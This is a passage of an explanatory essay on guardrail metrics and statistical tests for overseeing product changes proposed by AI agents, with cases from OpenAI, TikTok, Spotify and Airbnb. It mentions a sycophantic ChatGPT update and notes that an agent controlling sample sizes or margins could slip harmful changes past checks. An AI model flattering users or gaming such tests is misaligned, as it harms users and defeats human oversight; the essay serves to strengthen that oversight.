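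Users caught the problem, complaining as soon as OpenAI finished releasing HH on a Friday. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it, and the full rollback began on Monday and took about a day. But the version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also too flattering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that the last couple of updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test of HH against GG measures only how much worse HH is, because any harm that GG already causes is present in both groups and cancels out.

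An average rating also could not reveal what was happening to the most vulnerable users. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some users in trouble were returning daily for hours at a time, which would look like success on a chart of user returns. These cases undermine the assumption that frequent use means the product is doing people good, although they can't be used to determine how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also undermines that assumption. Its heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

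Traces of the harm did appear in conversations. After releasing a less validating model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. If a new version raised that rate by a tenth, a test would need about 2.3 million users in each group to detect the rise reliably, according to the sample-size formula. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the test would have involved about 1% of them. OpenAI had enough users to detect such a change, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

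OpenAI says it now includes sycophancy evaluations in its launch process. It has also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on proxy measures or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. Unease like that which testers felt about HH could now be formal grounds for stopping a release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

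### Safety features that must not reduce engagement

Court documents describe a company applying engagement guardrails to features meant to protect users from overuse. The Hawaii complaint quotes internal TikTok documents in which "leadership's guidance" was to stay within "guardrail metrics" when designing safety features. One instruction was to keep any effect on time spent within "a reasonable threshold" and to have no effect on retention. For several features, the goal was to limit any drop in minors' time on the app to 5%. A product manager wrote of the screen-time tools that "our goal is not to reduce the time spent".

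The state's lawyers chose these extracts to support allegations, and CommonWealth Beacon reports that TikTok has called many of the claims in the states' lawsuits inaccurate and misleading. The extracts are still specific about the guardrail's purpose. TikTok introduced a default prompt after 60 minutes of daily use. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. Bringing the average down to 60 minutes would have taken a drop of 45%, nine times the 5% limit, so a version that did what the tool's name suggests would have failed if the limit applied to it.

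The choice of success metric mattered too. OPB reports that TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Manila Bulletin (2024), describing a similar complaint by Kentucky, adds that reducing teenagers' screen time was not a success metric. If a tool has no target for reducing use and a guardrail against reducing it, the tool can pass every test without reducing use at all.

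TikTok has also tested its safety system as a whole. Android Authority (2026) describes a leaked internal report that says TikTok withheld safety features of its recommendation algorithm from about 15 million people in 2022 to measure the effect on daily active users. The Next Web, summarising Bloomberg's account of the document, reports that the test ran for up to a year. The unprotected group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% carried themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking any rule, while almost 10% broke the rules. The review does not establish what part the videos played in his death, but a guardrail that counts only rule-breaking videos would have missed nearly nine in ten of the videos in these two groups.

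The reported purpose of this test was to find out how much the safety feature reduced engagement, although there is a legitimate reason to compare people with and without such a feature: it is the most reliable way to learn whether the feature works. TikTok says that user safety remains a top priority and that it continues to invest in it.

### One score or many vetoes

Once a company has both kinds of metric, it has to decide how they combine. Suppose it scores each change as

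0.4 × revenue + 0.4 × time spent + 0.2 × satisfaction

with satisfaction taken from a survey. A change raises revenue by 0.5% and time spent by 0.3%, and lowers satisfaction by 0.8%. Its score is 0.20 + 0.12 − 0.16 = +0.16, so the company launches it. After 20 changes like this one, revenue is up by 10%, time spent is up by 6% and satisfaction is down by 15%, and every score along the way was positive.

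The weights determine how much loss in one metric a gain in another can offset. Here, a 1% gain in revenue offsets a 2% loss of satisfaction. People who propose changes one at a time may never find many such trade-offs, but an agent searching for high scores will find them if they exist. AgentX's lifetime-value score allows the same kind of trade-off.

Separate vetoes prevent such trades, but they can also block many harmless changes. If each guardrail test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, that change will pass ten independent guardrails only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Real metrics overlap, so the true figure is less extreme. Still, users lose out when noise blocks improvements, and reviewers who see constant false alarms get into the habit of approving flagged changes. Spotify warns that each added guardrail requires more data and that overly tight margins block good features.

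Another advantage of combined scores is that the company has to argue about the trade-offs before it sees the results. Without agreed weights, a team can always find a reason why the metric that went up matters more than the one that went down. Dmitriev and colleagues consider a single main criterion ideal and accept that it may combine several metrics. They keep guardrails separate from it.

That division suits agents well. A combined score can weigh outcomes a company is willing to trade off, such as revenue and minutes played, while a few vetoes cover losses to users that no gain would justify. If each of three vetoes has a 95% chance of passing a harmless change, 86% of harmless changes would pass all three. The other metrics can stay on the dashboard to help people interpret the results. At Microsoft, most teams compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment and use only a handful to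 decide whether to launch.

### Planting a known harm

Before a company has to rely on its metrics, it can measure how often they miss real harm by making the product slightly worse on purpose. It can first run A/A tests, in which both groups get exactly the same product, to measure how often a metric raises a false alarm. Kohavi and colleagues call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding problems in working systems and recommend running A/A tests continuously.

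1. Run A/A tests first. At the usual 5% level, each metric should show a significant difference in about one test in twenty. Fix any metric that does so much more often.
2. Choose a harm that nobody would dispute and that stops when the test does, such as a tenth of a second of extra delay or a few search results in the wrong order. Bing has deliberately worsened the relevance of its results for this kind of purpose.
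3. Before starting, write down which metrics should get worse, by roughly how much, and which might misleadingly improve.
4. Put the change through the normal process without telling the agent or the reviewers that it is a plant. Someone who does know must be able to stop it, and the software must make it impossible to launch.
5. Record whether the guardrails blocked the change, missed it or counted it as an improvement.
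6. Repeat with other harms.

If the harm shows up as an improvement, as it did with the Bing bug, the company needs a different metric, because more data will only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the test detects no change, either the metric does not respond to the harm or the test was too small.

Editing the data helps show whether the agent or the metric is the problem when a planted harm goes undetected, and it puts no users at risk. An analyst takes the results of an A/A test, lowers the guardrail metric by a known amount for one group, and gives the altered data to the agent. In the running example, with a million users in each group, a test can reliably detect a loss of about 0.4%, so the agent should catch an edit of that size about four times in five. If it does, but keeps missing a real planted harm that should lower the metric at least as much, the metric is probably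 the problem. Edited data cannot replace a real planted harm, because only the real harm tests whether such harms affect the metric at all.

Planting a few harms on purpose gives only a rough estimate of how often the guardrails catch them. If the guardrails catch 16 out of 20 comparable planted harms, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. Planting also can't test whether the guardrails would detect losses as small as those in the running example.

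Some harms are too serious to introduce deliberately as a test of the guardrails. TikTok's experiment amounted to doing this on a vast scale, and even the company's internal review recommended cutting the unprotected group to under 1% of users and the duration to seven days. A seven-day limit would reduce the damage but miss harm that takes longer to develop. For anything involving children, self-harm or mental health, a company can test its checks without exposing the public by giving a deliberately bad version to its automated evaluations and to paid testers who know the risks. OpenAI already has a suitable bad version in HH, and a new set of checks that would pass HH is not ready to be used on the next update.

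## Setting a tolerated loss and sizing the test

Once a company has a metric that responds to harm, it has to choose a margin, the largest loss it will tolerate in one experiment, and include enough users in the test to tell whether the true loss is smaller than the margin. It also needs a rule for unclear results, which are common in small tests, and that rule often determines whether a harmful change reaches users.

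### Two tests that can disagree

With an inferiority test, the company launches a change unless the data show harm, while with a non-inferiority test it launches only if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. Schultzberg calls the two "philosophical opposites" in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*. In the table, δ is the true relative change in the guardrail metric, negative for a loss, and *m* is the margin. The null hypothesis is the assumption that stands until the data contradict it.

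| | Inferiority test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | There is no loss: δ ≥ 0 | The loss is at least the margin: δ ≤ −*m* |
| Alternative | There is a loss: δ < 0 | Any loss is smaller than the margin: δ > −*m* |
| The change passes if | The data do not contradict the null | The data contradict the null |

A change can pass the inferiority test and fail the non-inferiority test on the same data. Suppose an experiment on the running example's product has a million users in each group and estimates a 0.15% loss on the guardrail metric, with a standard error of 0.14%. The margin is 0.25%. At a one-sided error rate of 5%, an estimated loss is significant only if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is 0.23% here. The estimated loss is smaller, so the change passes the inferiority test. But the true loss could plausibly be as large as 0.15% + 0.23% = 0.38%, which is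 more than the margin, so the change fails the non-inferiority test.

With ten million users in each group and the same estimated loss, both test results reverse. The standard error falls to 0.045%, so the loss is now statistically significant and the change fails the inferiority test. It passes the non-inferiority test because the data rule out any loss above about 0.22%.

Having too little data also affects the two tests differently. The next table uses a 1% margin and the running example's metric, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

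| Users in each group | Inferiority test passes a change that loses 1% | Non-inferiority test passes a change that loses 1% | Non-inferiority test passes a harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 5% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 5% | 17% |
| 124,000 | 20% | 5% | 80% |

An inferiority test passes 95% of harmless changes at any sample size, but with a small sample it also passes nearly all harmful ones. An agent that controls the sample size could therefore get almost any change past the test by keeping samples small. Under a non-inferiority test, small samples mostly reduce the agent's own chances of a launch.

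Despite this weakness, rules of the inferiority type are common. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), by Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta, covers launches meant to leave the main metrics unchanged, such as moving code to a new system. It reports that most experimentation platforms approve these launches when the confidence interval contains zero. Alcain, Kang and colleagues expect such launches to make up a growing share of experiments as code becomes cheaper to write. The paper also reports that people often give up on non-inferiority tests because the tests need so many users.

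Spotify lets new teams start with inferiority tests, which need no margin, to avoid discouraging people who are still learning to experiment. Schultzberg reports that almost all teams move to non-inferiority tests within a year. That reason for starting gradually does not apply to an agent, which from its first day can use a margin that someone else has set.

### Choosing the margin

Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* gives the example of a team that tolerates up to 50 milliseconds of extra loading time. The experiment finds a slowdown of 20 milliseconds, with a confidence interval from 5 to 35. The page is almost certainly slower, but the change passes because the whole interval lies within the 50-millisecond margin. If the interval ran from 5 to 65, the change would fail, because the slowdown could be larger than the team had agreed to accept.

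Choosing the 50-millisecond margin requires more than statistics. Someone has to judge how much slower a page can get before users suffer, and how much they would gain in return. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, instead of picking a round number. When the guardrail is the number of users who return each month, converting the percentage into people helps. If 60 million normally return, a 1% margin means accepting a loss of up to 600,000.

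The company also has to fix the margin before it sees any results. *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026) warns that teams who define a regression after seeing the results will explain every one away. A language model can produce such explanations faster than a team can, so the agent running the experiment should not be able to edit the margin.

A margin that is too loose lets harmful changes pass, while one that is too tight gives frustrated teams an incentive to remove the guardrail, as Spotify warns. A loss that is tolerable in one launch may also not be tolerable when repeated across 200 launches.

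### How many users a margin needs

The required number of users follows from two conditions. Let *c* be the metric's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. With *n* users in each group, the standard error of the relative change is *c*√(2/*n*).

1. To pass at a one-sided error rate of 5%, the estimate has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors above −*m*.
2. If the change is harmless, 80% of estimates lie above −0.84 standard errors. For the test to have 80% power, all of these have to pass.

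Together, these conditions mean that the margin has to span 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors. Setting *m* = 2.49*c*√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 12.4*c*²/*m*²

The multiplier is smaller than the 16 in the earlier sample-size formula because this test is one-sided. If a company instead requires the whole of a two-sided 95% confidence interval to lie above −*m*, it is using a 2.5% error rate and still needs a multiplier of about 16.

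In the running example *c* is 1, so testing a 1% margin requires about 124,000 users in each group, and testing a 0.1% margin requires 12.4 million. Testing a margin of 0.02%, the loss each of the agents' changes causes, would require 309 million in each group, more than three times the product's user base. Even if the company put every user into a single experiment, the smallest margin it could test with 80% power would be about 0.05%.

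A more typical test, with a million users in each group, supports a margin of 0.35%. A harmless change then passes 80% of the time, and a change by the agents that causes a 0.02% loss passes 76% of the time. The test is working as designed, because that loss is well within the margin.

Noisier metrics need larger samples. If the standard deviation is three times the mean rather than equal to it, every required sample grows ninefold, and a 1% margin takes 1.1 million users in each group. Companies can reduce the sample they need with CUPED, which uses each person's behaviour before the experiment to remove predictable differences between users. Rydberg puts the saving at about half the sample. For the 0.02% margin, that would still leave 155 million users in each group, even with a standard deviation equal to the mean.

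The formula also assumes that the change does no harm. A change with a true loss of 0.5%, half of a 1% margin, passes only about 34% of the time with 124,000 users in each group. To pass 80% of the time, it would need four times as many users, because the distance between the true loss and the margin is half what the formula assumes. Teams therefore have a reason to ask for wider margins even when their changes are acceptable.

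### Spotify's rule for several guardrails

An experiment usually has more than one guardrail. In a set of 1,296 recent Spotify experiments, Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, found a median of four guardrails and two target metrics. Schultzberg and colleagues set out the rule that Spotify's platform uses to combine them. It recommends a launch only if all four of these conditions hold:

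1. At least one target metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No target metric or guardrail is significantly worse, and neither are certain other metrics, such as the share of users who have a crash.
4. No quality check finds a fault in the experiment, such as groups whose sizes do not match the planned split.

Spotify also runs rollouts, in which a team already intends to launch and only wants to confirm that nothing breaks. These have no target metric, so the decision depends mostly on the guardrails.

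In a non-inferiority test, a false positive means passing a change whose true loss is at least as large as the margin. Suppose a change has a loss that large on one of ten guardrails and must pass all ten to launch. It has at most a 5% chance of passing that one guardrail, and having to pass the other nine can't raise its chance of launching above 5%. Adding guardrails therefore doesn't require a stricter error rate.

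Target metrics do need a correction for multiple testing. A significant improvement in any one of them is enough for a change to succeed, so each extra target metric gives a useless change another chance to pass. Spotify divides the 5% error rate by the number of target metrics. With two targets and ten guardrails, each target is tested at 2.5%. Many companies would divide by all twelve metrics and get 0.4%. Testing the guardrails at 0.4% instead of 5% would roughly double the number of users each one needs.

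Schultzberg also argues that if a guardrail passes by mistake but the target metric truly improved, launching was the correct decision. That is too generous when the aim is to prevent harm, because guardrails exist to stop changes that improve the target at the expense of something else. The 5% limit still holds, but it applies to each change separately. If agents proposed 1,000 changes that each lost exactly the margin on one guardrail, about 50 could pass.

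**Power.** More guardrails also mean that more good changes fail. Even with only five independent guardrails at 80% power each, a harmless change passes them all just 33% of the time. To correct for this, Spotify gives each metric a smaller share of the risk of wrongly rejecting a good change. If β is the acceptable risk for the whole decision and there are *G* guardrails, the experiment needs enough users to give each metric a power of

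1 − β/(*G* + 1)

The extra 1 accounts for the requirement that a target metric improve. The chance that at least one requirement fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, which is β, so the correction works however the metrics are related.

With five guardrails and β at 20%, each metric needs 96.7% power. This raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 12.4 to about 24, so a 1% margin requires about 242,000 users in each group. A 0.1% margin requires about 24 million in each group, and the two groups together would take up nearly half of the running example's users. Going from five guardrails to ten increases the required sample size by only about 15%.

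Schultzberg and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments for each of several designs, with five target metrics, five guardrails and four further checks. In the results below, every change deserved to launch.

| Design | Launched, independent metrics | Launched, metrics that move almost together |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.5% | 61.8% |
| Stricter error rates only | 32.3% | 75.6% |
| Spotify's full correction | 85.9% | 95.2% |

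When metrics move together, the full correction requires more users than necessary. But in the Spotify experiments where Schultzberg could estimate the correlation between metrics, it was typically close to zero, so the column for independent metrics is probably the better guide. The simulations don't cover a case that matters for supervision, where a change improves its target but worsens one guardrail by more than its margin. For that case, the evidence for the rule is the proof of the 5% limit.

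The third condition partly protects against margins that are too wide. With ten million users in each group, the change in the earlier example was within its margin but significantly worse, so this condition could block it. The condition could also block the change in the loading-time example. But to limit false alarms, Spotify splits one error rate across all of these checks, which makes each one less sensitive. With a million users in each group and 14 checks sharing a 5% error rate, the estimated loss must reach about 0.38% to count as significant, compared with 0.23% for a single check.

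Anyone auditing such a system should confirm which error each setting controls, because even Spotify's glossary mixes them up. It describes a false negative as missing a real regression. That is true of an inferiority test, but in a non-inferiority test a false negative blocks a harmless change.

Even with good tools, many experiments are too small to meet this standard. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* counts an experiment without a clear effect as informative only if it had enough power on every metric. About 64% of experiments produced usable evidence of any kind, and the share ranged from 16% to 76% across teams. The rest were invalid, too small or stopped early. The paper also notes that teams could raise this share by planning for larger effects, which would make their tests less precise. Agents rewarded for conclusive tests could do the same by widening their margins.

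### Scoring the expected loss

Alcain and colleagues propose a measure that still penalises small tests but doesn't simply pass or fail a change. Their expected loss is the probability that the change does harm, multiplied by the average size of the harm if it does. For an estimate *x* with standard error *s*, it equals

*s*φ(*x*/*s*) − *x*Φ(−*x*/*s*)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. Changes with an expected loss above 1% are blocked, those between 0.3% and 1% go to reviewers, and the rest launch.

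If the estimated effect is exactly zero, the expected loss in the running example depends on the size of the test. With a million users in each group, it is 0.06% and the change launches. With 20,000 it is 0.4% and the change goes to reviewers, and with 2,000 it is about 1.3% and the change is blocked. Noisier results therefore make a launch less likely, which is the reverse of how Jiang and colleagues' A/B Agent treats noisy losses.

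The evidence for these thresholds is thin. Alcain and colleagues fitted them to 17 past experiments, of which an expert committee had launched 14 and blocked three. When they left out each experiment in turn and predicted the committee's decision from the others, the method matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. A simpler rule based only on the probability of harm did equally well. Matching the committee's decisions also doesn't show that those decisions were right. The 1% threshold is fifty times the loss from each change in the running example, so this method would let those changes through as well.

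As a refinement, the paper suggests pulling noisy estimates towards the average of past launches. It acknowledges that blocking a harmful change would then take much stronger evidence. If agents start proposing riskier changes than people did, the past average would also make those changes look safer than they are.

### Airbnb's guardrails and the hidden house rules

Airbnb built its guardrail system to stop one team's improvements from damaging metrics that matter to other teams. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three checks, built around a threshold *t* for each metric:

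- **Impact:** the estimated loss must not exceed *t*.
- **Power:** the standard error must be smaller than a set fraction of *t*, such as 0.8.
- **Significant loss:** for especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, any statistically significant loss counts as a failure, however small.

The impact check compares the estimate with *t* without allowing for uncertainty, so it is weaker than a non-inferiority test with the same margin. When the standard error is 0.8*t*, a change that truly loses *t* passes half the time, and one that loses 2*t* passes about 11% of the time. A pass rules out only losses above roughly 2.3*t*. But the impact check needs only about a quarter as many users as a non-inferiority test with a margin of *t* and 80% power.

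Airbnb can also raise *t* for experiments that cover a smaller share of users, so that they finish in a similar time. Because the standard error doubles when the number of users falls to a quarter, *t* would have to double too. A larger *t* is reasonable if the change will only ever affect those users, since the loss across the whole company is still smaller. But if the company plans to launch the change to everyone, it is tolerating twice the harm just because the test was small.

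When a change fails a check, the affected teams and other stakeholders decide whether it should go ahead. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them.

PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes an Airbnb test in which the team responsible for bookings hid the house rules at checkout. Bookings rose, but review ratings, one of the guardrails, fell. Guests had probably booked homes whose rules did not suit them and found out too late. The team could have collected far more data on bookings without discovering the problem. The guardrail worked because Airbnb already measured how stays turned out and the drop was large enough to detect during the test.

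The monthly figures are harder to interpret. PostHog says Airbnb runs thousands of experiments a month. If 1,000 harmless changes were tested at the minimum size, the impact check would flag about 106 of them by chance on a single metric, four times the number Airbnb reported. Airbnb's number may be lower because most tests were much larger than the minimum, or because the checks covered only changes that teams wanted to launch. We also can't tell from the figures how many of the five stopped changes were harmful, or how many harmful changes passed.

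### Where guardrails work best

Guardrails are good at catching sudden, large damage to something the company measures, because detecting a large loss takes far fewer users than detecting a small one. In the running example, an inferiority test with an 80% chance of detecting the loss needs about 124,000 users in each group for a 1% loss, 5,000 for a 5% loss, and 1,240 for a 10% loss. A product with 100 million users can collect that many within minutes, but metrics can be noisier over such short periods, and frequent checks require a correction for repeated looks at the data.

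Airbnb takes advantage of this with a separate system that analyses results in near real time. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues explain in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* that the system covers only the first 24 hours of an experiment, which they consider long enough to catch any major problem. A slower, more comprehensive analysis then takes over.

This protection becomes more valuable as agents write more of the code. Rydberg points out that improvements get harder to find as a product matures, while bugs that cause crashes or slow down loading stay just as easy to introduce. More changes mean more of these bugs, and an automatic check can stop each one without waiting for a person to notice.

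A company can use both kinds of test on the same experiment. It can run an inferiority test from the first hour and switch off a change that is clearly doing damage. Before launch, the change should also pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail. If there are too few users to test the agreed margin, the company can run the experiment for longer where that narrows the estimate, or decide not to launch, but it should not widen the margin to fit the data.

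## Adding up small losses across many launches

A margin limits the loss from a single launch but not the total across launches, because the baseline for each new test already includes the losses from earlier ones. In the running example, each launch lowers the guardrail metric by only 0.02%, but 200 launches lower it by 3.9%.

### Each control group contains the earlier losses

Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* describes an experiment that slows an app by 5 milliseconds and passes its guardrail check. If fifty such changes launch over a year, the app is 250 milliseconds slower. Suppose a page took 1,000 milliseconds to load in January. By December the control group waits 1,250 milliseconds, because its version of the page includes all fifty launches. The treatment group in the next test waits 1,255 milliseconds, so the test correctly measures a slowdown of 5 milliseconds.

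A record of passed tests is therefore weak evidence about the total loss. With a margin of 0.25% and enough users for 80% power, about 200 of every 590 changes that each lower the metric by 0.125% would pass, and together those 200 would lower it by 22%. A company could try to prevent this by setting a limit on the total loss and dividing it among all its launches. But to keep 200 launches within a 1% limit, each would need a margin of 0.005%, and testing that margin would take about five billion users in each group.

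One launch by YouTube's agents shows how hard it is to recognise a small loss. The agents refined a ranking model's activation functions, the formulas that transform signals inside a neural network. Wang and colleagues report that this raised the main metric for that part of the site by 0.12%, a significant gain. For YouTube as a whole, the estimated effect was −0.02%, with a 95% interval from −0.05% to +0.01%, so there may have been no loss, or even a small gain. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.015%, roughly a ninth of that in the running example's typical test. Even a test this precise would detect a significant loss only about a quarter of the time if the true effect were −0.02%.

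### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical researchers have discussed the same problem, which they call bio-creep, since at least 2003. When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one and require only that it be non-inferior. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the new comparator, a useless drug could eventually win approval.

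In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated how often a series of trials would lead to the approval of an ineffective drug. Each series began with a drug that worked. Patients on a placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten further trials each compared a new drug with an approved one, usually the one with the best estimated effect. To be approved, the new drug had to keep at least half of the comparator's estimated benefit over placebo. A drug counted as ineffective if patients on a placebo had the bad outcome at no more than 1.1 times the rate of patients on the drug.

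Bio-creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In most settings, fewer than 1% of series approved an ineffective drug, and the highest rate was 6%. Bio-creep was more common when the comparator's effect changed. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%, so past results overstated how well the comparator still worked. Up to 16% of those series approved an ineffective drug.

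*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) concluded, less reassuringly, that the risk may be great even when the standard drug's effect is constant. The conclusions probably differ because the studies defined harm differently. The 2015 study measured how often trials approve a drug that loses too much of the standard drug's effect, which would matter for an antibiotic against pneumonia. That stricter standard suits a product guardrail better, because a company would object to losing 4% of its returning users long before the product became useless.

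The simulations' relevance to products depends on which of their conditions carry over. A drug trial with no placebo group has to assume that the old drug still works as well as it used to. A changing comparator is less of a problem for a single A/B test, because the test measures both versions of the product at the same time. But changing effects still matter when a company adds up results from different months, because the effect of an early launch may have grown or faded since its test.

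Other conditions are less favourable to products. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's rule required each new drug to keep part of an estimated benefit over placebo, which linked every approval to the original placebo trial. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends such a link to protect against bio-creep. An ordinary guardrail has no such link to last year's product, so its tolerance resets with every launch. The simulated series also had only ten follow-up trials, while the platform in the running example reaches 200 launches in about ten weeks.

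People who end up with the wrong treatment add to the risk. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Online experiments also mix the groups when a person sees the old version on a phone and the new one on a laptop. This makes the groups more alike, so a real loss looks smaller.

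In the simulations closest to product launches, each new drug's effect was drawn from a range centered near the current standard's effect, much as each product change starts from the current product. When the new drugs were slightly worse than the standard on average and varied little, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of series. When they were as good as the standard on average, the figure was 0.2%. Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran these versions only with the falling share of patients who could benefit, so the results do not isolate the effect of slightly worse candidates, but they suggest that the candidates' average quality matters a great deal.

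Evidence from real trials supports this. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to calculate how well they would filter out inferior treatments. Assuming that 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard, an average of 52% of those that passed would still be worse. But Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, found that new treatments in 63 registered trials did slightly better than the old ones on average. They concluded that a general decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

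### When successful launches lose on average

The changes a company launches can be harmful on average even if the changes its agents propose are not. Suppose the agents' proposals are as likely to help a guardrail metric as to hurt it, but the ones that help the target metric tend to hurt the guardrail. If the company launches the proposals with good target results, most of its launches will hurt the guardrail. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) worked out the algebra at Netflix in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, to find out whether launching changes that improve one metric also improves another. The same algebra gives the average effect of a launch on a guardrail.

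The model needs these quantities:

- *x* and *g* are a proposal's true effects on the target and the guardrail. Across all proposals both follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations τ<sub>x</sub> and τ<sub>g</sub>.
- ρ is the correlation between *x* and *g*. It is negative when proposals that help the target tend to hurt the guardrail.
- *x̂* is the estimated target effect, which equals *x* plus noise with standard error *s*.
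- The company launches a proposal when *x̂* is greater than 1.96*s*.
- *k* is that threshold divided by the standard deviation of the estimates, so *k* = 1.96*s*/√(τ<sub>x</sub>² + *s*²).
- λ(*k*) = φ(*k*)/(1 − Φ(*k*)) is the average of the values above *k* on a standard bell curve. As before, φ is the curve's height and Φ the area to its left.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. The estimates contain both real differences and noise, so their standard deviation is √(τ<sub>x</sub>² + *s*²). The average estimate among launched proposals is this standard deviation times λ(*k*).
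2. For a proposal with estimate *x̂*, the expected guardrail effect is *x̂* times ρτ<sub>g</sub>τ<sub>x</sub>/(τ<sub>x</sub>² + *s*²). This is the ordinary regression slope, the covariance of *g* and *x̂* divided by the variance of *x̂*.
3. Multiplying the two results gives the average guardrail effect of a launch:

ρ · τ<sub>g</sub> · (τ<sub>x</sub>/√(τ<sub>x</sub>² + *s*²)) · λ(*k*)

Suppose ρ is −0.3, τ<sub>g</sub> is 0.05%, and the real differences on the target are as large as the noise, so τ<sub>x</sub> = *s*. Then *k* is 1.39 and about 8% of proposals launch. The fraction in brackets is 0.71 and λ(*k*) is 1.84, so the average launch changes the guardrail by −0.3 × 0.05% × 0.71 × 1.84, or about −0.02%. This is the loss assumed in the running example. About 2,400 experiments would produce 200 launches, which together would lower the guardrail by nearly 4%. Around a third of those launches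 would improve the guardrail, so nobody looking at individual results would find a consistent pattern of harm.

If ρ is zero, the average guardrail effect is zero and the steady loss disappears, but random variation remains. With a standard deviation of 0.05% per launch, the total after 200 launches would typically be about 0.7% above or below where it started. If ρ is positive, as when a faster page improves all the metrics, launches raise the guardrail on average.

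Larger tests of the target help little. With nine times as many users, the noise falls to a third and 27% of proposals launch, but each launch still loses 0.017% on average. The loss comes from a real trade-off between the two metrics, so measuring the target more precisely does not remove it.

The model leaves out guardrail screening, which can reduce these losses. *AgentX*, for example, keeps a change only if the target gain is both significant and above a set minimum, and the guardrails show no unacceptable damage. How much a screen helps depends on its margin and the size of the test. The next table shows the model with a non-inferiority test on the guardrail included, assuming the noise in the two metrics is unrelated.

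| Users in each group | Margin | Proposals that pass the guardrail, among those with a significant target gain | Average guardrail effect of a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail test | – | 100% | −0.020% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 74% | −0.013% |
| 8 million | 0.25% | 98% | −0.018% |
| 8 million | 0.125% | 63% | about 0 |

A precise test with a tight margin can remove the loss entirely, but it needs 16 million users per experiment and blocks more than a third of the changes that improved the target. The same test with a 0.25% margin blocks almost nothing and leaves most of the loss. A typical test with a million users in each group removes about a third of the loss.

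The value of −0.3 is an illustration. None of the companies in the preceding sections has published the correlation for its own agents, and it probably differs between pairs of metrics. A company can estimate it from past experiments, but simply correlating the estimated effects can mislead. People who use a product heavily tend to score high on many metrics at once, so chance differences between groups move several estimates together. Chou and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Heavy users click more and also stay longer, but a change that only adds clickbait does not make people stay.

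### Adding up the estimates

Tests that are each too small to detect a loss can detect one together. A company can add up the estimated guardrail effects of everything it has launched, including estimates that were not statistically significant. Spotify recommends this as one part of what it calls a longitudinal guardrail, which tracks a metric across many experiments. In its example, 40 launches with an estimated slowdown of 2 milliseconds each add up to 80 milliseconds, which is worth investigating even if no single estimate was significant.

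The method works because losses in the same direction add up faster than noise does. After *N* launches that each lose δ, the total loss is *N*δ, but its standard error is only √*N* times that of one test. In the running example, a test with 8 million users in each group has a standard error of 0.05%. A single one-sided test at the 5% level then has about an 11% chance of detecting a 0.02% loss. Over 200 launches, the total loss is about 4% with a standard error of 0.71%, so it is more than five standard errors from zero and almost certain to be detected.

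An 80% chance of detection requires the total loss to reach 2.49 standard errors, as in the formula for non-inferiority tests. That takes *N* = 6.2*s*²/δ² launches, where *s* is now the standard error of one guardrail estimate. The table shows this number of launches and how much the metric has lost by then.

| Loss per launch | 8 million users in each group | 1 million users in each group |
|---|---|---|
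| 0.05% | 7 launches, 0.35% lost | 50 launches, 2.5% lost |
| 0.02% | 39 launches, 0.8% lost | 310 launches, 6% lost |
| 0.01% | 155 launches, 1.5% lost | 1,240 launches, 12% lost |

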